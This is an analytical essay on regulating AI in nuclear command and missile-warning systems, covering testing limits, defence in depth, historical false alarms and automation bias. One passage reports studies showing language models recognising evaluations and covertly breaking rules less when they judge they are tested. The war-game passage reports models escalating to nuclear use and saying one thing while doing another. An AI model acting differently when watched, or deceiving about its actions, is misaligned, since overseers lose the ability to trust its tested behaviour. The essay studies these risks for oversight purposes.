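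A percentage is also less certain when it is based on fewer plans. If the 97 per cent came from 100 independent plans, the true figure could be between about 91 and 99 per cent. The organisers saw no hallucinations, but even if they checked 1,000 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Producing more outputs does not necessarily make the estimate more certain. In the second experiment, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems. If a tool's mistakes depend mainly on the problem, that is closer to 20 trials than to 6,000, and 20 trials without a failure would show only that the error rate is below about 15 per cent.

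More experiments followed in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that, after a larger experiment in May, the programme's director said early results again showed much faster decisions and analysis was continuing. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) also emphasises speed in describing the latest DASH.

A regulator could turn these experiments into a performance test. Software can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel for a plan, but judges must assess whether the plan is tactically valid. Kadambi allows for such cases with a "constructed measure", a scale whose levels the regulator defines in words. The judges would need written definitions of a valid plan and should not know whether a person or a machine wrote each plan.

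### Language models in simulated crises

Choosing a response to an international crisis is harder to test, because experts disagree about the right answer. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes simulations in which one language model played all eight countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested, which are now well out of date, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

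Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) used short questions instead of long games in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. They gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios and compared the actions the models recommended. The models tended to recommend less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Some models, including Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B, also recommended much more escalation than others. Replacing the model in a command tool could therefore change the tool's advice, even if both models had similar general test scores.

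In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. The models could announce one action and take another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered or fully accommodated its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

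The 95 per cent figure comes from a game designed around nuclear escalation, in which Payne's models played leaders. No government has proposed giving a model that role, so the figure does not estimate how often AI would start a nuclear war. The effect of the deadline is more useful to a regulator, because real crises have deadlines. A tool that gives cautious advice in an open-ended exercise may give different advice when an officer has five minutes to decide. Testers should therefore vary the deadline, the countries and the wording of the same crisis and measure how much the advice changes. They can do this without agreeing on the right answer, although consistent advice can still be bad.

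### Why a good score can mislead

Developers often present scores on general benchmarks, standard sets of questions or puzzles. Khlaaf and West contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for its intended use. A high score on puzzles is little evidence that a model can identify a missile launch. They also criticise the Israeli military's use of language models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, because such models can be very inaccurate in Arabic. A good average score across many languages would not help someone whose words the model had mistranslated.

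Tests made for the task can also give misleading results. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical weapon whose developers train it on data from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe. If they keep adjusting it to improve those results, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training data covered them. The ONR report says that test data should be completely independent of the training data. An outside body could hold the test events for the warning aid and report only whether it passed, so the developer could not gradually fit the software to those events.

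Some language models can also recognise that they are in a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish test conversations from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. There is evidence that this recognition affects behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's models covertly broke rules less often when their written reasoning described the situation as a test. Training greatly reduced the rule-breaking, but the study could not rule out that better recognition of tests explained part of the improvement.

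This undermines the trial-number calculation, which assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in service. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 60,000 clean trials show only how it behaves in tests. The problem is most serious for language models that plan operations or act as agents. The warning aid only classifies sensor data, so it is unlikely to reason about being tested, but it could still react to small differences between simulated and real signals. For a planning tool, testers could replay real requests from past operations and compare the results with those from invented exercises. They could also check a sample of its work in service. Neither method would reliably show how the tool would behave in its first nuclear crisis.

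### When a prescriptive rule works better

Saltini and Pan warn that prescriptive safeguards may not keep up with new ways for AI to fail and can create a false sense of security. Both points are reasonable, but a numerical performance requirement that nobody can test also creates a false sense of security. Saltini and Pan accept that objective criteria are not always available and that civil nuclear regulators have kept some prescriptive rules for this reason.

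A prescriptive rule is better when the permitted error rate is too low to measure and an inspector can check the required feature directly. For example, testing cannot show that a warning aid will send a false report to commanders less than once in a million years, but an engineer can examine the network to verify that the aid has no connection that lets it send reports. A prescriptive rule is also better when there is no time to recover from a failure, or when an adversary may look for cases that the tests missed.

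Kadambi expects a mixture of the two kinds of rule in most cases. For the warning aid, a regulator could set limits on errors and response time while prescribing that the officer can always see the original sensor data. It could also forbid the aid to learn from live data while in service, because such a system may change and become unsafe, as the ONR report warns. A developer who released a new version would have to repeat the relevant tests.

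Aviation already combines the two approaches. Regulators set a numerical limit on catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems. For software, the consequences of a failure determine how strict the development process must be, and developers don't have to prove by testing that the software meets the limit. This process normally relies on tracing each line of code to a written requirement, which doesn't work for a neural network that has learned its behaviour from examples.

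The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been adapting the process to machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). Developers must define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. They must also show that their data represents those conditions, keep the test data separate, and check that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output. The paper covers only models that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025 EASA proposed turning its guidance into formal specifications.

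For the warning aid, the operational design domain would specify the satellites, radars, weather, missile types and amount of traffic for which the developer had evidence. The aid could then alert the officer when an event fell outside those limits. This would be a real improvement, but a warning centre cannot choose what an enemy launches, whereas an airline can usually keep its aircraft out of untested conditions. The officer would most need the aid in a crisis, when events are most likely to fall outside its tested limits. A regulator should therefore require developers to test what the aid does outside its domain as well as inside it.

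In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published Britain's general directive for military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It requires project teams to plan for safe and responsible use throughout a system's life and to keep evidence that they have done so. Named senior officers are responsible for this in each part of the ministry. The directive builds on the ministry's principle that AI must perform reliably within acceptable limits, but it leaves individual projects to set those limits.

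That is sensible for a directive that covers everything from office software to weapons. But if a regulator applied the directive unchanged to the warning aid, the programme office could set its own limit on false alarms and then design the test of whether the aid met it. The authority that sets the safety goal should also approve the limits derived from it, and someone outside the programme should choose the test events.

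## Building independent layers of protection

No practical test can show that the warning aid's errors are rare enough, so safety has to depend largely on the protection around the aid. Reactor engineers also use equipment whose failure they cannot rule out, and they guard against that failure through defence in depth. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), is the standard account. It arranges a plant's protection in five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails. The last two columns of the table below adapt these levels to a command system.

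| Level | Reactor | Command system | Example for the warning aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults through cautious design and good construction | Prevent the error | A narrow task and software that does not change in service |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Detect the error | A cross-check against the older radar display |
| 3 | Control foreseeable accidents with dedicated safety systems | Limit what the AI can cause | No connection through which the aid could send a report |
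| 4 | Stop a severe accident from getting worse | Recover before an irreversible act | A procedure for withdrawing a false report |
| 5 | Protect people outside the plant after a release | Contain the crisis afterwards | A quick explanation to the other side of any forces that moved |

Level 5 is much weaker in a command system because nobody can recall a missile, whereas authorities can evacuate people living near a damaged reactor. Nearly all the useful protection therefore has to work before launch. People in a command system also have less time than reactor operators. According to the IAEA, operators in most severe reactor accidents have a substantial period between the first fault and the point when they can no longer prevent core damage. An intercontinental missile arrives in about 30 minutes, and a submarine-launched missile can arrive sooner. The same few people may have to detect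 an error, limit its effects and recover from it within minutes, which makes it hard to keep the levels independent.

Engineers have tried to apply the five levels to another field before. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* proposes objectives for each level in protecting nuclear sites from attackers. It also points out that a site's physical barriers are not independent layers, because detecting or delaying an intruder only helps if someone responds. The layers of a command system similarly depend on its communications network, so they are not independent either.

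The IAEA adds that having several layers does not justify running a plant with one missing. The same principle is the reason for switching off the warning aid when the older display is broken.

### Layers that already exist

For missile warning, the United States uses satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and radars, which then track the missile. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a rocket motor to a satellite, but it does not produce a missile's radar track. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report, describes how the data reached commanders at the time. The satellites and the newest submarine-missile radars sent data directly to four command posts. One of these posts, NORAD, the US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning, also sent the other three its own analysis, so their duty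 officers could compare it with the direct data.

Other layers protect the weapons. The two-person rule requires at least two cleared and trained people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect procedure. The Department of the Air Force requires that no single operator can send the launch command for a ground-launched missile, and that no two independent human errors can lead to a launch. Coded locks keep a bomb from arming, or a missile from launching, until a code arrives through command channels. The locks must also have an indicator that shows any tampering and that an attacker cannot reset.

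Protection inside the warhead has to work with or without human intervention. The Department of Defense describes two kinds of component that do this. A "stronglink" is a switch that blocks electrical energy from the firing system unless it receives one particular pattern of pulses. A "weaklink" is a part the warhead needs in order to detonate, built to fail early in a fire or crash. In a fire, the weaklink fails before the heat can defeat the stronglink, so the weapon can no longer detonate. Each weapon typically has two stronglinks with different patterns, so a flaw in one does not defeat the other.

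These protections work against accidents, saboteurs and disobedient crews, but not against a valid order based on a false warning. Protection against such an order has to work before the order is given.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) contains a rule that a regulator could borrow. Work on nuclear explosives must have two independent measures that can each interrupt every credible sequence of events leading to an unintended detonation. One should act as early in the sequence as practical and the other as late as possible. The order ranks eliminating a hazard above engineering around it, and engineering above procedures. By that ranking, the warning aid is poorly protected because the radar cross-check, the crew's review and the senior conference all depend on people following procedures.

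### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive. Simulated attack data had got into NORAD's live computer system. Prevention had failed, and the display gave officers little help in detecting the error because the simulation was meant to look like an attack. The layer of separate sensors worked, because officers checked with the satellites and radars and found no missiles. General Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, later wrote that tests could not reproduce the exact failure and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD planned a test facility separate from the live system, which is a good example of a preventive layer because it works even if nobody finds the original fault.

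At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD reported no launches, but the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and then showed intercontinental missiles, while the Pentagon's command post received signs of a submarine attack. Hart and Goldwater found that officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

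The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's outgoing messages. To check the lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some zeros to twos, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. On 6 June engineers recreated the fault while looking for it, and bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that this time officers stopped the alarm before it reached a conference of senior commanders.

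Prevention therefore failed in June 1980, but detection through the direct sensor data worked. Recovery mostly worked too, since the crews shut down their engines. However, the conference procedure had already started the departure of the Pacific Command's airborne command post, so it took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. A foreign observer could have mistaken the takeoff for preparation for war.

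Hart and Goldwater concluded that the whole system had worked because people corrected the machines. GAO, Congress's auditor, was less reassured and told a hearing in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It said the chip cost 46 cents, while the repairs and better test facilities cost over $16 million. GAO's caution seems justified for AI. Two of the three clues in June 1980 existed because the data was nonsense, but a neural network's false alarm could be consistent and plausible, as the 1979 simulation was.

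NORAD changed the format of its test message and added a display of its outgoing data. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting bombers. Even so, the defence secretary told President Carter to be prepared for another false alert and to rely on "human safeguards", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

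The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 came from a fault in the satellite warning. Soviet ground radars could not have seen real missiles until they rose above the horizon several minutes later, so protection depended on the judgement of one officer, Stanislav Petrov, who had to decide before a second kind of sensor could confirm or rule out an attack. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that a detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks, but if they all used the same satellite data, as seems likely, they amounted to one layer of protection.

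American conference records show roughly how often the later layers were needed. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America. Four events in that period led to a conference of senior commanders, and none led to the final type, which includes the president. This is a good record, but four conferences without a mistaken escalation are still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 53 per cent, compared with the 1 in 100 used in the illustrative event tree.

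The warning aid combines satellite and radar data into one label, which could weaken the layer of protection that worked in 1979 and 1980. Commanders who saw only the label could not tell when the two sensors disagreed. A regulator should require each sensor's data to reach the command posts by a route that bypasses the aid.

### Surrounding the AI with simple software

Britain's civil nuclear regulator has commissioned research on how to use AI components that will sometimes fail. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) gives developers three possible arguments for using such a component: the wider system stays safe whatever the AI does, other parts of the system prevent its errors from causing harm, or the AI removes larger risks than it adds.

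The argument from tolerance works when engineers can show that every possible output is safe. For example, an AI system might adjust a valve that physically cannot open too far. Adelard points out that a random number generator would also be safe there, so the developer still has to show that the AI is useful. A false attack label is dangerous if people believe it, so the warning aid cannot rely on this argument and needs something to catch its errors.

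Simple software can do part of this by monitoring the aid. An environment monitor checks whether the inputs are within the conditions the AI was designed for. A health monitor checks for signs of trouble inside the model, such as low confidence. A behaviour monitor compares the output with fixed limits. Adelard warns against relying heavily on software that detects unfamiliar inputs, and says that nobody should treat a model's confidence value as a probability or use it in reliability calculations. These monitors often depend on the same training data or the same model as the output they check. Whatever makes the warning aid's label wrong can therefore also make its confidence score high.

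A behaviour monitor with plain rules is more independent. Suppose a small program receives the aid's label (attack or no attack), the older radar's result (track, no track or no coverage) and the result of a data-integrity check (pass or fail). These inputs have only 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, so an engineer can decide in advance what the officer should see in each.

| Data check | Aid's label | Radar result | What the officer sees |
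|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Attack | Track | "Attack" |
| Pass | Attack | No track or no coverage | "Unconfirmed: check sensors" |
| Pass | No attack | Track | "Sensors disagree" |
| Pass | No attack | No track or no coverage | "No attack" |
| Fail | Either | Any | No label, only the original sensor data |

For larger programs, engineers can use model checking, which examines every state that a model of the design can reach. Abeywickrama and colleagues used it on the controller that slows or stops their imaginary inspection robot. Model checking proves properties only of the model, so engineers must still make sure that the real software and equipment match it.

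The program does not delete an unconfirmed attack label, because the label may be right and radar may not have detected the missile yet. The program also does not add a full new layer of protection, because if the officer then checks the same radar by eye, a false radar track could defeat both the program's check and the officer's. An analyst therefore should not multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent.

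This design suits outputs that engineers can list, but not free-text advice. If a language model wrote three paragraphs on whether a rival was preparing to attack, a program could block certain words or require a source for each claim, but it could not tell whether the text gave too much weight to weak evidence or failed to mention that a satellite was out of service. Adelard notes that when engineers cannot identify all the actions an AI system might take, a monitor can react only after the system has entered an unsafe state. With written advice, that state may be a commander's mistaken belief, which software cannot observe.

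Ordinary software can check some AI advice if it is in the right form. An AI planner could list aircraft, routes and times, and a conventional program could reject any plan that would leave an aircraft without enough fuel. Adelard similarly suggests that engineers test an AI's plan on a simulated copy of the plant before using it. If the check is good, the AI can fail often without causing harm. No comparable program can check a judgement about a rival's intentions. A regulator could therefore limit AI to outputs in a fixed format near nuclear decisions, and allow free text only for work that people have hours to review.

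### What shared causes do to the risk

In the event tree for the warning aid, the radar cross-check misses 1 false label in 100. Suppose, though, that 5 per cent of the false labels come from corrupted data that also defeats the radar display. The check fails every time in those cases and 1 time in 100 in the rest, which gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6 per cent. The yearly risk becomes 0.2 × 0.0595 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1.2 in 100,000, which is six times the original estimate and about 120 times the goal. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent protections.

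The table compares two ways of responding. All figures are illustrative. Each added check misses 1 false label in 100 from other causes.

| Arrangement | False labels that pass the sensor checks | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Radar check with no shared cause | 1% | 2 in 1,000,000 |
| Radar check with 5% shared cause | 6% | 1.2 in 100,000 |
| The same, plus another display of the same data | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
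| The same, plus a separate sensor on its own line | 0.06% | 1.2 in 10,000,000 |

Adding another display of the same data barely reduces the risk, while adding a separate sensor brings it close to the goal. Even if the shared cause accounted for only 1 per cent of false labels, it would double the original risk.

The human layers could fail for the same reason. Two displays that agree are persuasive, and if the crew accepted every false warning that both displays showed, the yearly risk would rise to about 1 in 10,000. An adversary who could corrupt the shared data at will would be more dangerous still, because each attempt would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success even if the crew and the senior conference performed as well as usual.

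If false labels occur once in five years, nobody could measure a 5 per cent share from experience. Engineers can instead look for shared causes directly by listing everything two layers have in common, such as power, cables, clocks, software libraries and maintenance staff. They can then disable or corrupt each item in a test and see which layers fail. Reactor designers do something similar for fires and floods, and they physically separate duplicate safety systems. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) reports that experience since 1996 has shown a need for more independence and diversity between levels. It warns that small reactors on one site may share a control room or a cooling pool.

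Some equipment has no independent backup. A reactor has only one pressure vessel, for example, so designers compensate with better materials, regular inspections and larger safety margins. A military network that carries every sensor's data would need equally strict treatment, but a second network would be better.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that a second AI model may not provide an independent check on the first. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

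Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and developers differed. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, and that models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

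These studies tested older language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, so their percentages do not apply to a sensor classifier. They still give a regulator good reason not to assume that different models' errors are independent. Suppose a second warning aid also mislabels 1 harmless event in 1,000, but is wrong on 30 per cent of the events that fool the first. Requiring both to agree would cut false labels by 70 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent if their errors were independent. A developer who wants credit for a second model should have to measure how often both models fail on the same difficult events. A model that uses different sensor data would probably be more useful than one from a different company.

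### When another layer makes things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that redundant safeguards can cause accidents by making a system more complex and harder to understand. In one of his cases, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons flew near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 the plane caught fire and crashed on the ice nearby. If one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, the accident could have looked like the attack the crew was there to confirm. The false alarm of June 1980 also supports his argument, since NORAD's test message was itself a safeguard.

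In a 2004 article on nuclear security, Sagan also warned that people may do less when they expect someone else to catch a problem, and that organisations may take more risks because they feel protected. Suppose a force adds a reviewer who stops half of the false warnings that the duty officer passes on. If the officer then relaxes and misses 3 false labels in 100 instead of 1, the total risk is 50% higher than it was without the reviewer.

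Risk analysts reply that this is an argument for choosing layers carefully. In *On the Role of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informed Regulation* (1999), Sorensen and three other advisers to the NRC described two approaches. A "structuralist" regulator asks what would happen if each barrier failed and requires another behind it. A "rationalist" regulator uses risk estimates to decide which protections are worth having, and adds more where the estimates are uncertain. A rationalist would compare the risk of the whole system with and without the new reviewer, and reject the reviewer if it raised the total.

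That answers Sagan in principle, but the estimates are weakest for shared causes and complacency, the problems he describes. A regulator could require at least the Department of Energy's two independent measures, regardless of the estimated risk. Anyone who proposed a further layer would have to show, with the crew that will use it, that it lowers the total risk. The burden of proof should be lighter for a passive measure, such as removing an unnecessary connection, because it adds little complexity and nobody has to operate it.

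### Automatic pauses

Stock market circuit breakers are a civil example of a layer that gives people time to respond. US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close for the day. Regulators introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, and the breakers halted trading four times in March 2020. The thresholds are public and fixed in advance, so no official has to decide during a panic whether to stop the market.

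Even a very short pause can work. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated selling drove down prices within minutes. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. Pauses can also backfire. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it twice closed the market early. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt.

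A command system could tolerate a pause in its AI more easily than a pause in its warning. Suppose the warning aid stops sending labels for one minute if it reports several attacks while the radar shows none. On the illustrative figures, the officer has five minutes and needs two for the check, so two would remain after the pause. The original sensor data would stay visible throughout. No nuclear-armed state would accept a 15-minute halt to all missile warning, which would use up half the flight time of an intercontinental missile.

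An adversary might trigger the pause just before attacking. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar concern in 1980, when they asked whether officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. The pause must therefore not affect the older display or the officer's own line to commanders, and the force should practise working without the aid.

Conventional targeting can usually tolerate longer pauses. A force could stop the target-nomination tool for 15 minutes if officers suddenly began to reject many more of its proposals than usual. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, that would delay 250 of them, which is worthwhile to find out whether the tool has gone wrong. The same pause could be fatal in air defence, where a missile may be seconds away. An exchange can also halt all its traders at once, but a military force cannot pause its enemy's AI.

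## Giving people a role they can carry out

Two of the warning aid's protections, the duty crew's review and the senior conference, rely entirely on people, and the radar cross-check works only if an officer reads the screen correctly. A regulator who relies on an officer should specify the conditions in which the officer can catch an error, just as an engineer specifies the power and maintenance a pump needs. When those conditions are absent, the regulator should stop counting the officer as a protection.

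An officer who checks an AI's output needs five things: time to check it before it takes effect, information that does not come from the AI, authority to refuse it without wrecking their career, training that includes cases in which the AI is wrong, and a workload that leaves time to investigate doubts. Someone with hundreds of decisions to make in a shift will not investigate the one that looks odd. Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. For example, extra time is of little use to an officer who can see only the AI's label, because they have little to check it against.

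### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

"Human control" can describe very different arrangements. The most important difference is what happens when the person does nothing.

| Form of control | What the person does | If the person does nothing | What the person most needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Authorises every action before it starts | Nothing happens | Time and information for every case |
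| Supervision with a veto | Watches, and stops actions that look wrong | The action goes ahead | Constant attention and a quick way to stop it |
| Limits set in advance | Decides where, when and against what the system may act | The system acts within the limits | Knowledge of how the system will behave in conditions it has yet to meet |

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, drawing on Hawley's more than 35 years of work on Army air defence as a psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire until an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator vetoes it, an arrangement engineers call "on the loop".

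Militaries have also set limits on weapons in advance for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot, the Navy's Phalanx gun and its Aegis combat system among weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) wants the Pentagon to direct AI agents in a similar way. Commanders would qualify agents on particular tasks, tell them what to achieve, and take responsibility for the risk. Nichols cites tests by the research nonprofit METR that show how hard it would be to set the limits. One recent model solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander therefore cannot assume that an agent that can do a hard task can also do an easy one.

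Nichols also wants agents that can keep working when they lose contact with their commander. In contrast, the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) proposes requiring autonomous weapons to switch themselves off if they lose radio contact. Switching off is the better default for anything that uses force, because a commander who is out of contact cannot tell whether the original limits still make sense. But it would be a bad default for the message router, since switching that off could cut off the commander as well.

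The warning aid puts its officer in two of these positions at once. A false alarm reaches commanders only if the officer approves it by sending a report. But if the aid labels a real attack "no attack", nothing happens unless the officer notices and intervenes. The claim that a human is in the loop is therefore misleading, because it holds only for false alarms.

### The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine

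The April 2026 revision of US joint targeting doctrine describes an expected shift from humans approving actions towards humans monitoring AI that initiates them. In a Bloomberg report on NDTV, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and denied that the department's AI autonomously selects or strikes targets.

The doctrine's chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present, so the two positions are compatible. The official did not define "critical operational decision". If choosing which of 1,000 proposed targets an officer sees first does not count as one, software could make that choice alone.

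The doctrine contains warnings about over-reliance on AI and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its separate policy on autonomous weapons. That policy requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which testers have no way to measure. Air-defence systems had a similar problem. Hawley writes that for about 20 years they operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined and that in practice could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

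### How people respond to an AI's advice

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice from a machine (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice in a simple military task, identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each participant had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, the participant then received advice from a source described as either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

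Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

But these percentages measure how often people switched answers, and switching from a wrong answer to a right one is a good use of advice. In practice, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 when choosing between two options, so many were close to guessing and had good reason to accept help. The experiment is therefore better evidence that background affects how people use AI than that any one group trusts it too much.

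*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the right answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent.

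A risk analyst should not use 3.9 per cent in an event tree, because that figure includes trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. The cadets' rate is close to the illustrative 1 in 10 for the warning aid's duty crew, but this is a coincidence. The cadets were identifying aircraft in a 12-minute survey for a few bonus marks, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how officers will treat a missile warning.

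Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is probably too high. If it were right, distrust would be a bigger problem than overtrust. The 236 cadets completed five easier rounds each, and 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, so about 520 of the easier rounds would have included advice. The reported rate is based on 516 trials, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change.

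The cause of the cadets' advantage is also uncertain. Kahn and her co-authors suspect that military and AI training explains it, but do not claim to have proved this. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent when practising against the civilians' 52 per cent, although the statistical model adjusts for this. The model cannot separate the effect of training from that of the three years between the surveys, when AI became much more familiar.

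Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The matched civilians switched at almost the same rate either way. This could be useful to a regulator, because an accurate summary of a tool's test results might help trained officers decide when to trust it, while an exaggerated one could do harm.

Neither experiment measured errors of omission, so they don't show how often the officer would overlook an attack that the aid had missed. The advice in both experiments was often wrong, whereas the warning aid is nearly always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A crew that sees one false attack label in five years has almost no chance to learn what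 the aid's mistakes look like.

### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot crews had a similar problem in 2003. The public and the Army thought the system had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army became complacent, according to Hawley. It then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper about relying on Patriot's automatic mode, which came from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the first 30 days of the Iraq war included 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered.

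On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired under self-defence rules, according to The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, an Australian Army account. Both men aboard the Tornado died.

Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. When radar interference created a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". He wanted only to prepare, but a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher became available. One launched an interceptor, which destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

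The officer had the authority to stop the engagement but had forgotten, or never knew, which mode the batteries were in. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring separate commands for preparing and firing, and a display that always shows what the system will do next. The Army's investigators instead recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

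Stricter human approval also had a drawback. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the decision largely removed Patriot from combat. The Army later added oversight and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests when events didn't follow the script.

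The Navy uses Aegis, an automated system similar to Patriot, differently. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), several qualified sailors help to identify each radar track, even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Sailors can turn on the automatic identification functions one at a time, whereas Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing. Navy training also stresses that the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft may be faulty.

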